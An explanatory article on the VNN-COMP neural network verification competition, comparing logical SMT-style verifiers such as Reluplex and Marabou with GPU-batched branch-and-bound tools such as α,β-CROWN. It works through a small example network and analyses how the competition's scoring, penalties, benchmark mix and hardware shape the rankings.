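# What the VNN-COMP neural network verification competition shows about the shift from logical solvers to GPU search

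## What is VNN-COMP, and what change of method is it said to show?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest, held since 2020, between programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. Each program, or verifier, receives a trained network, a property the network should satisfy and a time limit. It must either prove the property or find an input that violates it.

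Engineers want such proofs for networks in safety-critical systems. An input change that a person would not notice can alter a network's output. Testing can find such inputs, but it cannot show that none remain.

The first verifiers to handle networks of a useful size came from automated logic. VNN-COMP's organisers now report that the best entrants use a different design, which splits a problem into many subproblems, bounds the network's output on each and runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The rankings alone don't show how much of the lead comes from this design and how much from the conditions of the contest, though readers often take the results as proof that the design beats logical solvers.

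### What a verifier has to prove

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines the task for a network N, a set of allowed inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. The verifier must show that the output N(x) is acceptable for every allowed input x. An instance is one network with one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. VNN-COMP frames each instance as a search for an allowed input whose output is not acceptable. The instance is sat (satisfiable) if such an input exists, which makes the property false, and unsat if none exists, which means the property holds. "Unsat" is therefore the reassuring answer, a convention that comes from logic solvers.

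The most common property is robustness. For an image that a network classifies as a stop sign, a robustness query asks whether the class stays the same when every pixel can change by at most a small amount ε. Other properties concern control systems such as ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 small networks that take the distance, angle, heading and speeds of two aircraft as input and score five manoeuvres. One property is that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead.

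The activation function makes these questions hard. A ReLU returns max(0, x), so it passes a positive number through unchanged (the active case) and turns a negative one into zero (the inactive case). Each case is linear and easy to reason about, but a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every instance.

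### A network small enough to check by hand

To explain the methods, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use a network with two inputs and two ReLUs. With slightly simpler names for the variables, it is:

```
x₁ and x₂ lie between −2 and 2
p = x₁ + x₂         q = −x₁ − x₂
a = max(0, p)       b = max(0, q)
y = −a − b
```

The property is y > −5. A verifier has to prove this mechanically, but a person can see that it holds because q is always −p. This means a and b are never both positive, and y equals −|x₁ + x₂|, which never falls below −4.

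Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on the output by passing limits through the network layer by layer. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between −2 and 2, p and q each lie between −4 and 4. After the ReLUs, a and b each lie between 0 and 4, so y is at least −4 − 4 = −8. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because −8 is below −5. It doesn't give a counterexample either, because y could reach −8 only if x₁ + x₂ equalled both 4 and −4. Interval arithmetic allows this impossible case because it doesn't account for p and q depending on the same inputs.

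Now split the ReLU that produces a into its two cases.

If p ≥ 0, the ReLU is active, so a = p ≤ 4. Because q = −p, this also means q ≤ 0, so b = 0 and y = −a ≥ −4.

If p ≤ 0, the ReLU is inactive and a = 0. Then b is at most 4, and again y ≥ −4.

Every input falls under one of these cases, and both give a bound of −4, which is greater than −5, so the property holds and the instance is unsat. In the active case, the proof works only if the verifier applies the assumption p ≥ 0 to b as well as to a. If it applies the assumption only to a, it still lets b range from 0 to 4, and the bound is again −8.

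Another option is to split the inputs. Cutting the range of x₁ at 0 gives two halves, and interval arithmetic gives a bound of −6 on each. Cutting the range of x₂ at 0 too gives four quarters with a bound of −4 on each, which is enough. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective on small networks with few inputs, but often inadequate on large ones.

A better bound can also avoid the split. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output is then at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. For this network l = −4 and u = 4, so a ≤ p/2 + 2 and b ≤ q/2 + 2. Unlike the interval bounds, these still depend on the inputs, through p and q. Adding them gives a + b ≤ (p + q)/2 + 4. Since p + q = 0, a + b is at most 4 and y is at least −4, without splitting into cases.

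| Procedure | Lower bound on y | Proves y > −5? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, no split | −8 | no |
| Intervals, x₁ split at 0 | −6 | no |
| Intervals, x₁ and x₂ both split at 0 | −4 | yes |
| Intervals, a split, assumption on p not applied to b | −8 | no |
| Intervals, a split, assumption on p applied to b | −4 | yes |
| Linear bounds, no split | −4 | yes |

If the property were y > −3 instead, the instance would be sat, because the input x₁ = x₂ = 2 gives y = −4. Verifiers usually look for such counterexamples by falsification, for example with projected gradient descent (PGD). At the point (1, 0.5), y falls fastest when both inputs increase equally, and the search keeps increasing them until it reaches the corner (2, 2). Falsification can establish sat but never unsat, because a failed search doesn't prove that no counterexample exists.

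### Logical decision procedures

A logical decision procedure treats the network and the negated property as one formula and decides whether any assignment of values satisfies it. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the standard framework. An SMT solver combines a Boolean engine, which chooses between cases, with a theory solver, which checks whether the resulting arithmetic constraints have a solution. This design is called DPLL(T). For linear inequalities, the theory solver is usually the simplex method from linear programming.

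The direct way to encode a ReLU is as an "or" between its two cases. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that this scales badly because the Boolean engine may try every combination of cases and call simplex on each one, so the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

Reluplex, the 2017 solver of Katz and colleagues, delays splitting. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the two to have values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then repairs violations one at a time, linear constraints before ReLUs, and splits a ReLU only after repairing it a set number of times (five in their experiments).

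Bunel and colleagues trace Reluplex's first steps on the small network. Every variable starts at 0, and the solver adds the constraint y ≤ −5 to search for a counterexample. To satisfy the linear constraints, simplex sets y = −5, a = 1 and b = 4. Both ReLUs are now wrong, because p and q are still 0. Reluplex repairs b by setting q = 4, which breaks the equation q = −x₁ − x₂. Simplex restores the equation by moving both inputs to −2, which makes p = −4, so a should be 0 but is still 1.

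No counterexample exists, so the repairs cannot succeed and the solver eventually has to split on the sign of p. If p ≤ 0, a is 0 and b would have to reach 5, above its limit of 4. If p ≥ 0, the equation q = −p fixes b at 0, and a would have to reach 5. Both branches contradict the constraints, so the answer is unsat.

Logical solvers can also use a contradiction to skip parts of the search. Katz and colleagues describe a solver that makes eight nested splits, then finds that a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. If the fifth split caused the contradiction, the solver can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth splits together without exploring their alternatives. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), the full form of this technique, also stores the incompatible combination of splits as a new constraint, so the search never enters it again.

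Reluplex greatly outperformed general-purpose solvers at the time. Katz and colleagues compared them on eight simple properties, using two ACAS Xu networks and a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The optimiser Gurobi solved three. Among the SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Harder properties still took Reluplex a long time. One took about 110 hours in total for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on four other networks.

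Marabou is the successor of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that by default runs a procedure named DeepSoI instead of the Reluplex repairs. DeepSoI adds up how far the current values violate the ReLUs and tries to bring that total down to zero. Marabou can also produce a certificate that a separate checker uses to confirm an unsat answer. Full clause learning was still in development in 2024. Others still build on the original Reluplex algorithm, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

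### Branch-and-bound with linear bounds

Branch-and-bound keeps a list of subproblems. It takes one, computes a lower bound on the output, and discards the subproblem if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it splits the subproblem in two, on a ReLU or an input, and puts both parts on the list. It returns unsat when the list is empty, or sat as soon as it finds an input that violates the property.

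Performance then depends on how tight the bounds are and how long they take to compute. Older verifiers of this type solved a linear program for each subproblem, which gives fairly tight bounds but is slow. α,β-CROWN, the most successful entrant in VNN-COMP, uses linear bound propagation, the method applied to the small network above. It bounds an uncertain ReLU from above with the line through the two ends of its range, and from below with a line αz through the origin, adjusting the slope α between 0 and 1 to improve the result. It then substitutes these lines layer by layer, from the output backwards, until it has a single linear function of the inputs, whose minimum over a box is easy to compute.

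In deep networks the errors from these lines add up, so splitting is needed too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN* that ordinary bound propagation cannot use the constraint that a split adds. With two inputs x and y between −1 and 1, it bounds x + y by −2 and 2, whether or not an earlier split has established that x − y ≥ 0. They attach a multiplier β ≥ 0 to each split ReLU and add the constraint, weighted by β, to the function being minimised. Any such β gives a valid bound, and a few steps of gradient ascent search for values that give a tight one. Machine-learning libraries already run all of these operations on GPUs, so the verifier can bound a large batch of subproblems at once.

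Logical procedures and GPU-batched branch-and-bound differ in emphasis. Reluplex keeps an exact system of constraints and does more work on each subproblem to keep their number small, while GPU-batched branch-and-bound does little work on each and processes very many. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex is a special case of branch-and-bound, since it splits ReLUs and discards a subproblem when a relaxed version has no solution. Its relaxation is looser, and on the small network it allows a = 1 and b = 4, a pair that the linear bounds exclude.

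Developers of each kind of tool have since borrowed methods from the other. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou computes CROWN-style linear bounds at every new search state and feeds them to its solver. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes from integer programming and uses an exact mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, could be classed as either kind. Its developers present it as a DPLL(T) solver with clause learning, but it runs on a GPU and uses bounds from an abstraction of the network in place of an exact theory solver.

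### Which verifiers are complete

A verifier is sound if its answers are right. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it reaches a definite answer on every instance.

Bound propagation alone is incomplete. If the property is "output above zero" and the lower bound is negative, the property may be false or the bound may be loose, and the verifier cannot determine which. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains that branching makes the method complete. This works for a ReLU network because once the verifier has split every uncertain ReLU, each remaining piece is linear and can be solved exactly.

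That argument also depends on the split constraints. Suppose a verifier splits both ReLUs of the small network but computes bounds with intervals and ignores the constraints. When both ReLUs are active, it still computes a bound of −8 and has no ReLU left to split, even though that case contains only inputs with x₁ + x₂ = 0. Wang and colleagues make this point about bound propagation in general, and their β multipliers are one way to solve the problem.

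Reluplex and Marabou are complete for networks with piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU. α,β-CROWN is also complete on ReLU networks, through β-CROWN with branching. Logical solvers and GPU search therefore both guarantee an answer on paper for ReLU networks, so the usual reading of the competition cannot be that only logical solvers do. Katz and colleagues caution that floating-point arithmetic kept them from guaranteeing Reluplex's soundness in practice.

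Some entrants give up completeness or soundness. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier in the 2026 competition, is incomplete because it runs a gradient attack, then bound propagation without branching, and returns "unknown" if neither succeeds. SobolBox searches by sampling, and its developer states that its unsat answers are unsound.

A time limit makes completeness matter less, because a complete verifier that would need a week to solve an instance scores no more on it than an incomplete one that stops without an answer.

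### The competition

VNN-COMP grew out of a workshop at an AI symposium in 2019, and the first competition followed in 2020. The organisers' website counts the competition's years from the workshop. The 2020 edition was a friendly comparison with no winner. Teams ran their programs on their own machines, which had between 4 and 40 processors, so their times were not comparable. Since 2021 the organisers have run every entry themselves on rented cloud machines of roughly equal price.

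The organisers are researchers, mostly at universities in Germany, the United States and Britain, and several of them enter their own verifiers. The event is closely tied to the International Conference on Computer-Aided Verification (CAV), the main meeting of the formal-methods field. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It was part of the Symposium on AI Verification, held alongside CAV in Lisbon, where the organisers presented the results on 24 July 2026. Thirteen verifiers competed on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances.

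Two file formats make the comparison possible. Networks are stored in ONNX, a general format for exchanging trained models, and properties are written in VNN-LIB. The first version of VNN-LIB was a subset of the language that SMT solvers read. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can express properties that involve several networks at once. In both versions, a property file describes what would count as a counterexample, following the sat and unsat convention.

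### The claim of convergence

The organisers noticed the change of method early. In their review of the 2020 to 2022 competitions, Brix and colleagues observed that all teams had begun with ordinary processors (CPUs), but that by 2022 the top three all chose machines with a GPU and used branch-and-bound. They concluded that successful verifiers use hardware accelerators to handle tight encodings of the problem efficiently.

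Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues write in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the best tools "seem to converge" on methods that combine branch-and-bound with linear bound propagation on a GPU. A year later, Ladner and colleagues repeated the description without the hedge, writing that the best tools "are" such methods.

Both sentences describe the top-ranked tools. Neither mentions logical decision procedures, and it is others who infer that GPU search has beaten them. The description also doesn't fit all the top tools equally well. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, has a DPLL(T) design. PyRAT, third in both years, encloses the possible outputs in zonotopes, a family of symmetric polytopes, and its developers do not describe it as a CROWN-style linear-bound tool. "Convergence" is most accurate for α,β-CROWN itself and for the general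 approach of computing quick bounds and splitting the problem where they fail.

### Four explanations for the lead

The simplest explanation is that the method is better. Quickly computed bounds on many subproblems may prove things about networks more efficiently than exact reasoning on a few. Marabou's adoption of CROWN-style bounds suggests this, as do the experiments of Wang and colleagues, who measured speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude on a set of image-classification instances. Their baseline, however, was branch-and-bound with linear programs, not an SMT solver. The speed-up also combines the effect of the new bounds with that of the GPU they ran on, which the linear programs could not use. If the method explains the lead, GPU-style verifiers should stay ahead of logical ones when both run on the same CPU, and on problems for which nobody has tuned them.

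Favourable rules and hardware could produce the same ranking. A team may choose a machine with a GPU or one with many CPU cores at a similar price, so cloud computing prices determine how much parallel work each design can do. The time limit also matters, because a long enough limit will put a design that solves hard instances after hours ahead of one that finishes most instances in seconds. This explanation is hard to separate from the quality of the method, since linear bounds are inherently suited to GPUs and a defender of the method can fairly count that as a merit. A test on equal hardware would show how much of the lead comes from the chip, but not whether to subtract it.

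The mix of benchmarks might also explain the lead. In 2026 they ranged from ACAS Xu networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters to an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs and 138 million parameters. An exact constraint system needs variables for every neuron, so large image networks plausibly favour methods that compute bounds quickly, and a contest with more small control networks might produce a different ranking. The total score also depends on how many benchmarks a tool supports. Brix and colleagues concede that the ranking is "biased towards tools that support all benchmarks", since a verifier scores nothing on a benchmark whose type of network it cannot read. If the mix explains the lead, the lead should shrink or vanish on some benchmarks and be very large on others.

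The last possibility concerns which teams enter. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou took second place in 2023 and was the best verifier on CPUs. It is not on the entry lists for 2025 or 2026. Entering takes a lot of work. Brix and colleagues noticed a growing gap between the number of teams that registered and the number that submitted a verifier, and suspected that the work of supporting so many benchmarks put teams off. The rules also allowed teams to tune their settings for each benchmark, which favours larger teams. In 2026 the α,β-CROWN team listed nine members and the NeuralSAT team listed two. The ranking is still correct for the verifiers that entered, but it is limited as evidence about logical decision procedures because the best-known of them, Marabou, has no score in either of the years on which the claim of convergence rests.

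## How are points awarded, and what does the scoring reward?

A tool's place in VNN-COMP depends on a total that the organisers compute in three steps. Under the 2026 rules, which Ladner and colleagues set out, a tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample. It loses 150 points for each incorrect answer and gets nothing for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown". The organisers then divide the tool's points on each benchmark by the points of the best tool there, and add up the results. For a tool with c correct and w incorrect answers on a benchmark:

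```
points           P = 10c − 150w
benchmark score  S = 100 × P / (highest P of any tool on the benchmark)
                 S = 0 if P is negative
total            = sum of S over all benchmarks in the track
```

The floor at zero isn't in the written rules, but the organisers apply it throughout the results. The regular and extended tracks have separate totals, and the regular track determines a tool's official place. That track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, so a perfect total was 2,400, and α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0.

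### What a wrong answer costs

One wrong answer cancels the points from fifteen right ones. Returning a doubtful answer instead of "unknown" gains points on average only if such answers are right more than 15 times in 16, or about 94% of the time.

A wrong answer lowers a tool's total more on a small benchmark than on a large one. On safenlp, a set of 1,080 questions about small sentence classifiers, one wrong answer lowers a tool's score by about 1.4 of the 100 possible points. On cersyve, which has 12 questions about safety certificates for control systems, a tool can earn at most 120 points, and one wrong answer cancels them all. The verifier nnenum found three counterexamples there but made one error and ended at −120, which became a score of 0.

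A penalty can also raise other tools' scores. On soundnessbench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one incorrect one, for 440 points. Vibecheck, a new verifier from Stony Brook University, gave 53 correct answers and no incorrect ones, for 530 points. Vibecheck therefore received a benchmark score of 100 and α,β-CROWN received 83.0, although α,β-CROWN had solved six more instances. Without the penalty, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 and Vibecheck 89.8. The penalty reduced the overall gap between first and second place from 92.6 points to 65.4.

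The floor of zero on each benchmark score limits the damage from repeated errors. Agate, an early prototype, ended safenlp with −97,530 points but received a score of 0, the same as if it had never entered. Once a tool is well below zero points on a benchmark, further mistakes don't lower its score there or on other benchmarks.

### Every benchmark weighs the same

Dividing by the best tool's points gives every benchmark a maximum of 100, however many instances it contains. The 12 cersyve instances together count as much as the 1,080 safenlp instances, so one correct answer on cersyve is worth 90 correct answers on safenlp.

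Safenlp makes up almost a third of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, so a plain count of solved instances would largely measure how well a tool handles one small type of network. Scoring by benchmark avoids this, but it lets a benchmark's author decide how much each instance matters by choosing how many to include.

A score of 100 means that no other tool earned more points, but many instances may remain unsolved. For example, α,β-CROWN scored 100 by solving 38 of 60 instances on a benchmark of image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, built to be hard to verify.

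A tool's score also depends on which other tools enter. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 125 of the 200 instances in vit, a benchmark of vision transformers, and Kaulen and colleagues list its score as 100. In 2026 it solved 123 and scored 61.5. The drop was almost entirely due to ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales that finished tenth overall but reported proofs for all 200 instances. No tool found a counterexample for any instance, so ACT kept all its points and the other tools were scored against its total.

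The cifar100 benchmark of image classifiers is an even clearer case. The organisers scored the same answers from 2025 twice, once with a small numerical tolerance for checking counterexamples and once with none. The verifier NNV reported 190 proofs. With no tolerance, all 190 counted, and α,β-CROWN scored 67.9. With the tolerance, accepted counterexamples contradicted 19 of NNV's proofs, so NNV's score fell to 0 and α,β-CROWN's rose to 100, although α,β-CROWN's answers and points were the same in both scorings.

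Normalisation therefore makes individual scores hard to compare between years, but it didn't change the order of the top four verifiers in 2026. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, Vibecheck 3,108, PyRAT 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637, which is the same order as in the official table. Ranking by instances solved would move Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, from seventh to fifth.

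### How the rules changed after 2020

The 2020 edition named no winner, so the 2021 rules were the first to produce a ranking. A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a hard counterexample, but only 1 for a counterexample that random testing or a simple attack could also find. It lost 100 points for an incorrect answer. The fastest correct tool on each instance got a bonus of 2 points, and the second fastest got 1.

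*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists 10 points for every valid counterexample, a 150-point penalty and no time bonus. The 2025 and 2026 rules use the same values.

The changes are hard to date because the organisers reuse the text of the rules from year to year. In all three of the latest editions, they describe the penalty as having increased "compared to 2022", which suggests that it changed in 2023. Kaulen and colleagues write that they awarded no time bonus in 2025 "as opposed to previous years", but Brix and colleagues had used the same words a year earlier. The bonus was therefore gone by 2024 at the latest, and it may have ended in 2023 if Brix and colleagues had also copied the sentence. The results tables for 2025 and 2026 still have a column for the number of instances on which a tool was fastest,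 but the entry is 0 for every tool.

The time bonus favoured speed more directly than any other rule. If three tools solved every instance of a benchmark and always finished in the same order, the 2021 rule would give them 12, 11 and 10 points per instance, or scores of 100, 91.7 and 83.3 after normalisation. The slowest tool would lose almost 17 points despite solving every instance. That favours a verifier that bounds thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU, although a GPU doesn't guarantee a faster time. On the first ACAS Xu instance of 2026, nnenum took 0.99 seconds on a machine without a GPU, while α,β-CROWN took 2.37 seconds and NNV took 98.3 seconds. Under the current rules, all three earned 10 points.

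α,β-CROWN kept its lead after the bonus ended, finishing first in 2024, 2025 and 2026. GPU tools as a group didn't dominate straight away. In 2024 the tools in second to fifth place, which were PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum and NNV, all ran on the machine without a GPU. Three of the four entrants that chose a GPU machine took the last three places. Speed still helps a tool finish within the time limit, but the current rules don't reward any speed beyond that.

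The scoring change for easy counterexamples gets less attention, though it affects what we can learn about proof methods from the scores. A logical solver can look for counterexamples with the same gradient attack as a bound-propagation tool. Of the 3,164 instances α,β-CROWN solved in 2026, 1,182 (37%) were sat, meaning they had a counterexample. SuperSimple, the minimal verifier that does no branching, found 1,007 counterexamples.

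On the safenlp benchmark, SuperSimple found counterexamples for all 662 sat instances but proved only 161 of the 418 unsat ones, and it scored 76.2. If those counterexamples had earned 1 point each, as easy ones did in 2021, it would have scored 46.9. The current rule gives weak provers many points that have little to do with proving, which narrows the gaps between methods.

### How 86 answers cost NeuralSAT third place

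NeuralSAT, the GPU verifier built on a DPLL(T) design, finished fourth in 2026 with 1,725.5 points. PyRAT was third with 1,813.6. NeuralSAT's result on safenlp accounts for the difference.

| NeuralSAT on safenlp, 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 390 |
| Correct counterexamples | 573 |
| Points for 963 correct answers | 9,630 |
| Deduction for 86 incorrect answers | −12,900 |
| Points | −3,270 |
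| Benchmark score | 0 |

The best tools earned 10,800 points. If NeuralSAT's 86 incorrect answers had earned zero points instead of losing points, it would have earned 9,630, for a score of 89.2 (9,630 as a percentage of 10,800). Its total score would then have been 1,814.7, 1.1 points above PyRAT's.

Even that result would have depended on a third tool, ACT, whose 200 proofs on vit lowered PyRAT's score there by 21.9 points and NeuralSAT's by 19.7. If ACT had not entered, PyRAT would have been ahead again by about one point. The margin for third place in 2026 is too small to be evidence that either design is better.

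The cause of the penalties matters more, because 86 false proofs would be a serious fault, while 86 rejected counterexamples might be due to rounding. In 2025 NeuralSAT had no penalties on safenlp and scored 99.1. Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. list the same commit, or code version, for NeuralSAT. If the code didn't change, the difference must come from the instances or from how the organisers checked the answers.

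The checks on counterexamples changed in 2026. In earlier editions, a counterexample could violate the constraints by a small tolerance. In 2026, the input had to lie exactly within the allowed region, though a tool still got full points if the network's output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001. Attacks often push an input to the edge of the region, where a rounding error can put it just outside. Such an input could pass under the earlier tolerance, but under the new rule the answer is incorrect.

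The numbers fit this explanation well. Safenlp had 662 sat instances in 2026, and NeuralSAT's 573 accepted counterexamples and 86 penalties add up to 659. In 2025 it had found counterexamples for 645 of 647 sat instances. We would expect these totals if NeuralSAT again found nearly all the counterexamples and the organisers rejected 86 of them. Results for individual instances also support this explanation. In a run of almost 200 consecutive safenlp instances, all of NeuralSAT's penalties were on sat instances, which most of the other tools solved in a few seconds or less.

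Results from two other tools add some support. nnenum's penalties on safenlp rose from 0 to 54 in the same year, although its code had also changed. Agate had 661 penalties on that benchmark, and its developer attributes part of its poor result to a bug that produced invalid counterexamples. This confirms that the organisers deduct 150 points for an invalid counterexample as well as for a false proof.

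The stricter input check is the most likely explanation for NeuralSAT's penalties, but only the tool's output files could confirm it. The results mark each penalty with a cross and don't show which answer the tool gave, so some of the 86 could be false proofs. The matching commit is not conclusive either, because the team may have copied its old entry without updating it. The 2024 and 2025 entries for CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, also list the same commit, even though they link to different repositories and the later description adds new techniques.

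NeuralSAT would have done far worse without normalisation and the floor. It lost 14,100 points to 94 penalties across the regular track, and would have finished tenth, behind SuperSimple, if the organisers had simply added up each tool's points.

### Breadth against strength

A tool scores nothing on a benchmark it skips, so solving even a few easy instances on one more benchmark raises its score, as a comparison of Bright and NNV shows.

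NNV finished fifth in 2026, ahead of Bright in seventh, because it scored on more benchmarks. Bright uses GPU-batched branch-and-bound, but its developers have so far limited it to fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and it scored on 11 benchmarks. NNV computes the set of outputs a network can reach, mostly on the CPU, and scored on those 11 and eight others. Bright beat NNV on ten of the shared benchmarks and tied on the other, totaling 1,000.5 points to NNV's 810.7. NNV earned another 338.8 points on the remaining eight, for a total of 1,149.5.

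NNV averaged 42 points on those eight benchmarks. Bright could have gained at most 99.5 points by matching the best tool on all 11 benchmarks it entered. It would have gained more by entering three new benchmarks and scoring NNV's average on each. In this case the reward for breadth worked against GPU search, so it doesn't always favour the winning method.

Breadth does help explain why α,β-CROWN finished 618.5 points ahead of NeuralSAT. Of the 2026 entrants, these two come closest to a comparison between linear-bound search and a logical design. The lead breaks down as follows.

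| Source of α,β-CROWN's lead over NeuralSAT | Benchmarks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT solved nothing | lsnc_relu, traffic signs | 200.0 |
| Penalties took NeuralSAT to 0 | safenlp, soundnessbench | 183.0 |
| α,β-CROWN solved more instances, or the two tied | the other 20 | 235.5 |

More than 60% of α,β-CROWN's lead over NeuralSAT comes from four benchmarks on which NeuralSAT scored 0. On the other 20, α,β-CROWN won 14 and tied six, with an average lead of 11.8 points across the 20, so its advantage is real but much smaller than the totals suggest. The zeros on lsnc_relu and traffic signs are harder to interpret because the results omit any tool that timed out on every instance. A missing score can therefore mean that a tool ran out of time, which would be a weakness of its search, or that it couldn't handle the network at all, which might only be missing code.

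In the 2025 scoring without tolerance, NeuralSAT had no benchmark scores of zero, and the gap between the same two tools was 136.7 points over 16 benchmarks, or 8.5 per benchmark. In the scoring with tolerance, accepted counterexamples contradicted 12 of NeuralSAT's proofs on soundnessbench. Its score there fell from 84.0 to 0, and the overall gap grew to 239.9 points. Since a few zeros can change the gap this much, the larger gap in 2026 doesn't show that the logical design had suddenly fallen behind.

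The scoring rewards the amount of working code, because supporting so many benchmarks takes a lot of it, and a small team can now produce much more than before. Two people, including Stanley Bak, who is also an organiser of the competition, built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It scored on every benchmark in both tracks and finished only 65.4 points behind α,β-CROWN, which has a large team, in the regular track.

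Some of that code comes from shared libraries, which makes a tool's breadth hard to separate from its method. SuperSimple's only developer built it on auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library behind α,β-CROWN. The library already handles many kinds of layers and activation functions, and SuperSimple scored on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks without any branching. Anyone who builds a linear-bound verifier can start from the same library.

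A logical solver can cover a wide range too. Marabou's three developers listed 11 benchmarks in 2024, when the regular track had 12, and the solver finished third. But the regular track had doubled to 24 benchmarks by 2026, and a solver that still supported only 11 of them could score at most 1,100 points, even if it matched the best tool on every one. That score would have put it sixth.

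## Did the hardware and the time limits favour GPU search?

Now that the time bonus is gone, a GPU improves a verifier's score only when it turns a timeout into an answer. How often that happens depends on the machines the organisers rent and the time limits they set. The results suggest that a GPU helps a good verifier, particularly on large networks, but doesn't make a weak one competitive. They also suggest that longer time limits would help some GPU tools as much as CPU tools.

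### How a GPU bounds many subproblems at once

A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units and works best when they all perform the same operation on different numbers. Branch-and-bound can supply this kind of work because splitting a problem produces subproblems with different limits but the same network weights.

The small network with two inputs shows how this works. Cutting both inputs at 0 gives four quarters, and a verifier can put each quarter in its own column and pass all four through the network together:

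```
                   quarter 1   quarter 2   quarter 3   quarter 4
x₁                 −2 to 0     −2 to 0      0 to 2      0 to 2
x₂                 −2 to 0      0 to 2     −2 to 0      0 to 2
p = x₁ + x₂        −4 to 0     −2 to 2     −2 to 2      0 to 4
q = −x₁ − x₂        0 to 4     −2 to 2     −2 to 2     −4 to 0
a = max(0, p)       0 to 0      0 to 2      0 to 2      0 to 4
b = max(0, q)       0 to 4      0 to 2      0 to 2      0 to 0
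lowest y           −4          −4          −4          −4
```

The verifier computes each row for all four columns at the same time. For a larger layer with weights W and offsets c, it separates W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻. It then puts the lower limits of all the subproblems into one matrix L and the upper limits into another matrix U, with one column per subproblem. The limits after the layer are:

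```
new L = W⁺L + W⁻U + c
new U = W⁺U + W⁻L + c
```

These formulas are the same for four subproblems or four thousand, since only the number of columns changes.

Linear bounds work in a similar way. If the verifier splits ReLUs instead of inputs, it also stores each subproblem's fixed ReLUs, slopes α and multipliers β alongside the limits. The verifier then runs the usual branch-and-bound loop on a batch of subproblems at a time.

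GPU memory limits the size of a batch, because it has to hold the intermediate numbers for every subproblem in the batch. The developer of Agate, the early prototype that finished last in 2026, had to reduce the batch size for benchmarks with large networks.

The simplex method is much harder to batch. At each step, called a pivot, it exchanges two variables and rewrites its equations, and the next pivot depends on the new equations. On the small network, Reluplex moved both inputs to −2 only because an earlier repair had set q to 4. Two subproblems soon need different pivots, and different numbers of them, so a solver can't easily treat them as columns of one matrix.

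A logical solver can still work in parallel by giving whole subproblems to different processor cores. Marabou did this in 2021, as its developers explain in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021). But even a machine with 64 cores works on only about 64 subproblems at a time this way.

The difficulty applies mainly to exact simplex solving. Brix and colleagues point out that GPUs also made it more efficient to find approximate solutions to the linear programs in verification. A developer who accepts a slightly looser bound can therefore use a GPU for the same kind of problem.

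### What equal cost makes equal

In the 2020 edition, teams used their own machines, which had from 16 to 756 GB of memory. Later editions use machines rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and each team chooses which type to use.

| AWS machine | First offered | Virtual processors | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r5.12xlarge | 2021 (dropped in 2022) | 48 | 384 GB | none |
| p3.2xlarge | 2021 | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
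| m5.16xlarge | 2022 | 64 | 256 GB | none |
| g5.8xlarge | 2022 | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |

In 2022, the machines available from this table each cost about $3 an hour, and teams could also choose a much weaker machine with two virtual processors. Under the 2025 and 2026 rules, teams can choose a p3, m5 or g5 machine.

In 2021, teams that chose the GPU machine got 8 virtual processors instead of 48. This was a problem for verifiers that needed both a CPU and a GPU. The developers of ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois, reported that one chip delayed the other on the GPU machine. The α,β-CROWN team called that machine's CPU weak but still used it to run an exact mixed-integer solver on some benchmarks. Bak and colleagues noted that several teams wanted a strong CPU and a strong GPU together.

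The g5 machine has half the virtual processors and half the memory of the m5, but it adds a GPU. All ten teams that used a GPU machine in 2026 chose the g5. The rule change that made it available favoured mixed designs such as α,β-CROWN, which computes its bounds on the GPU and can still use Gurobi on 32 virtual processors.

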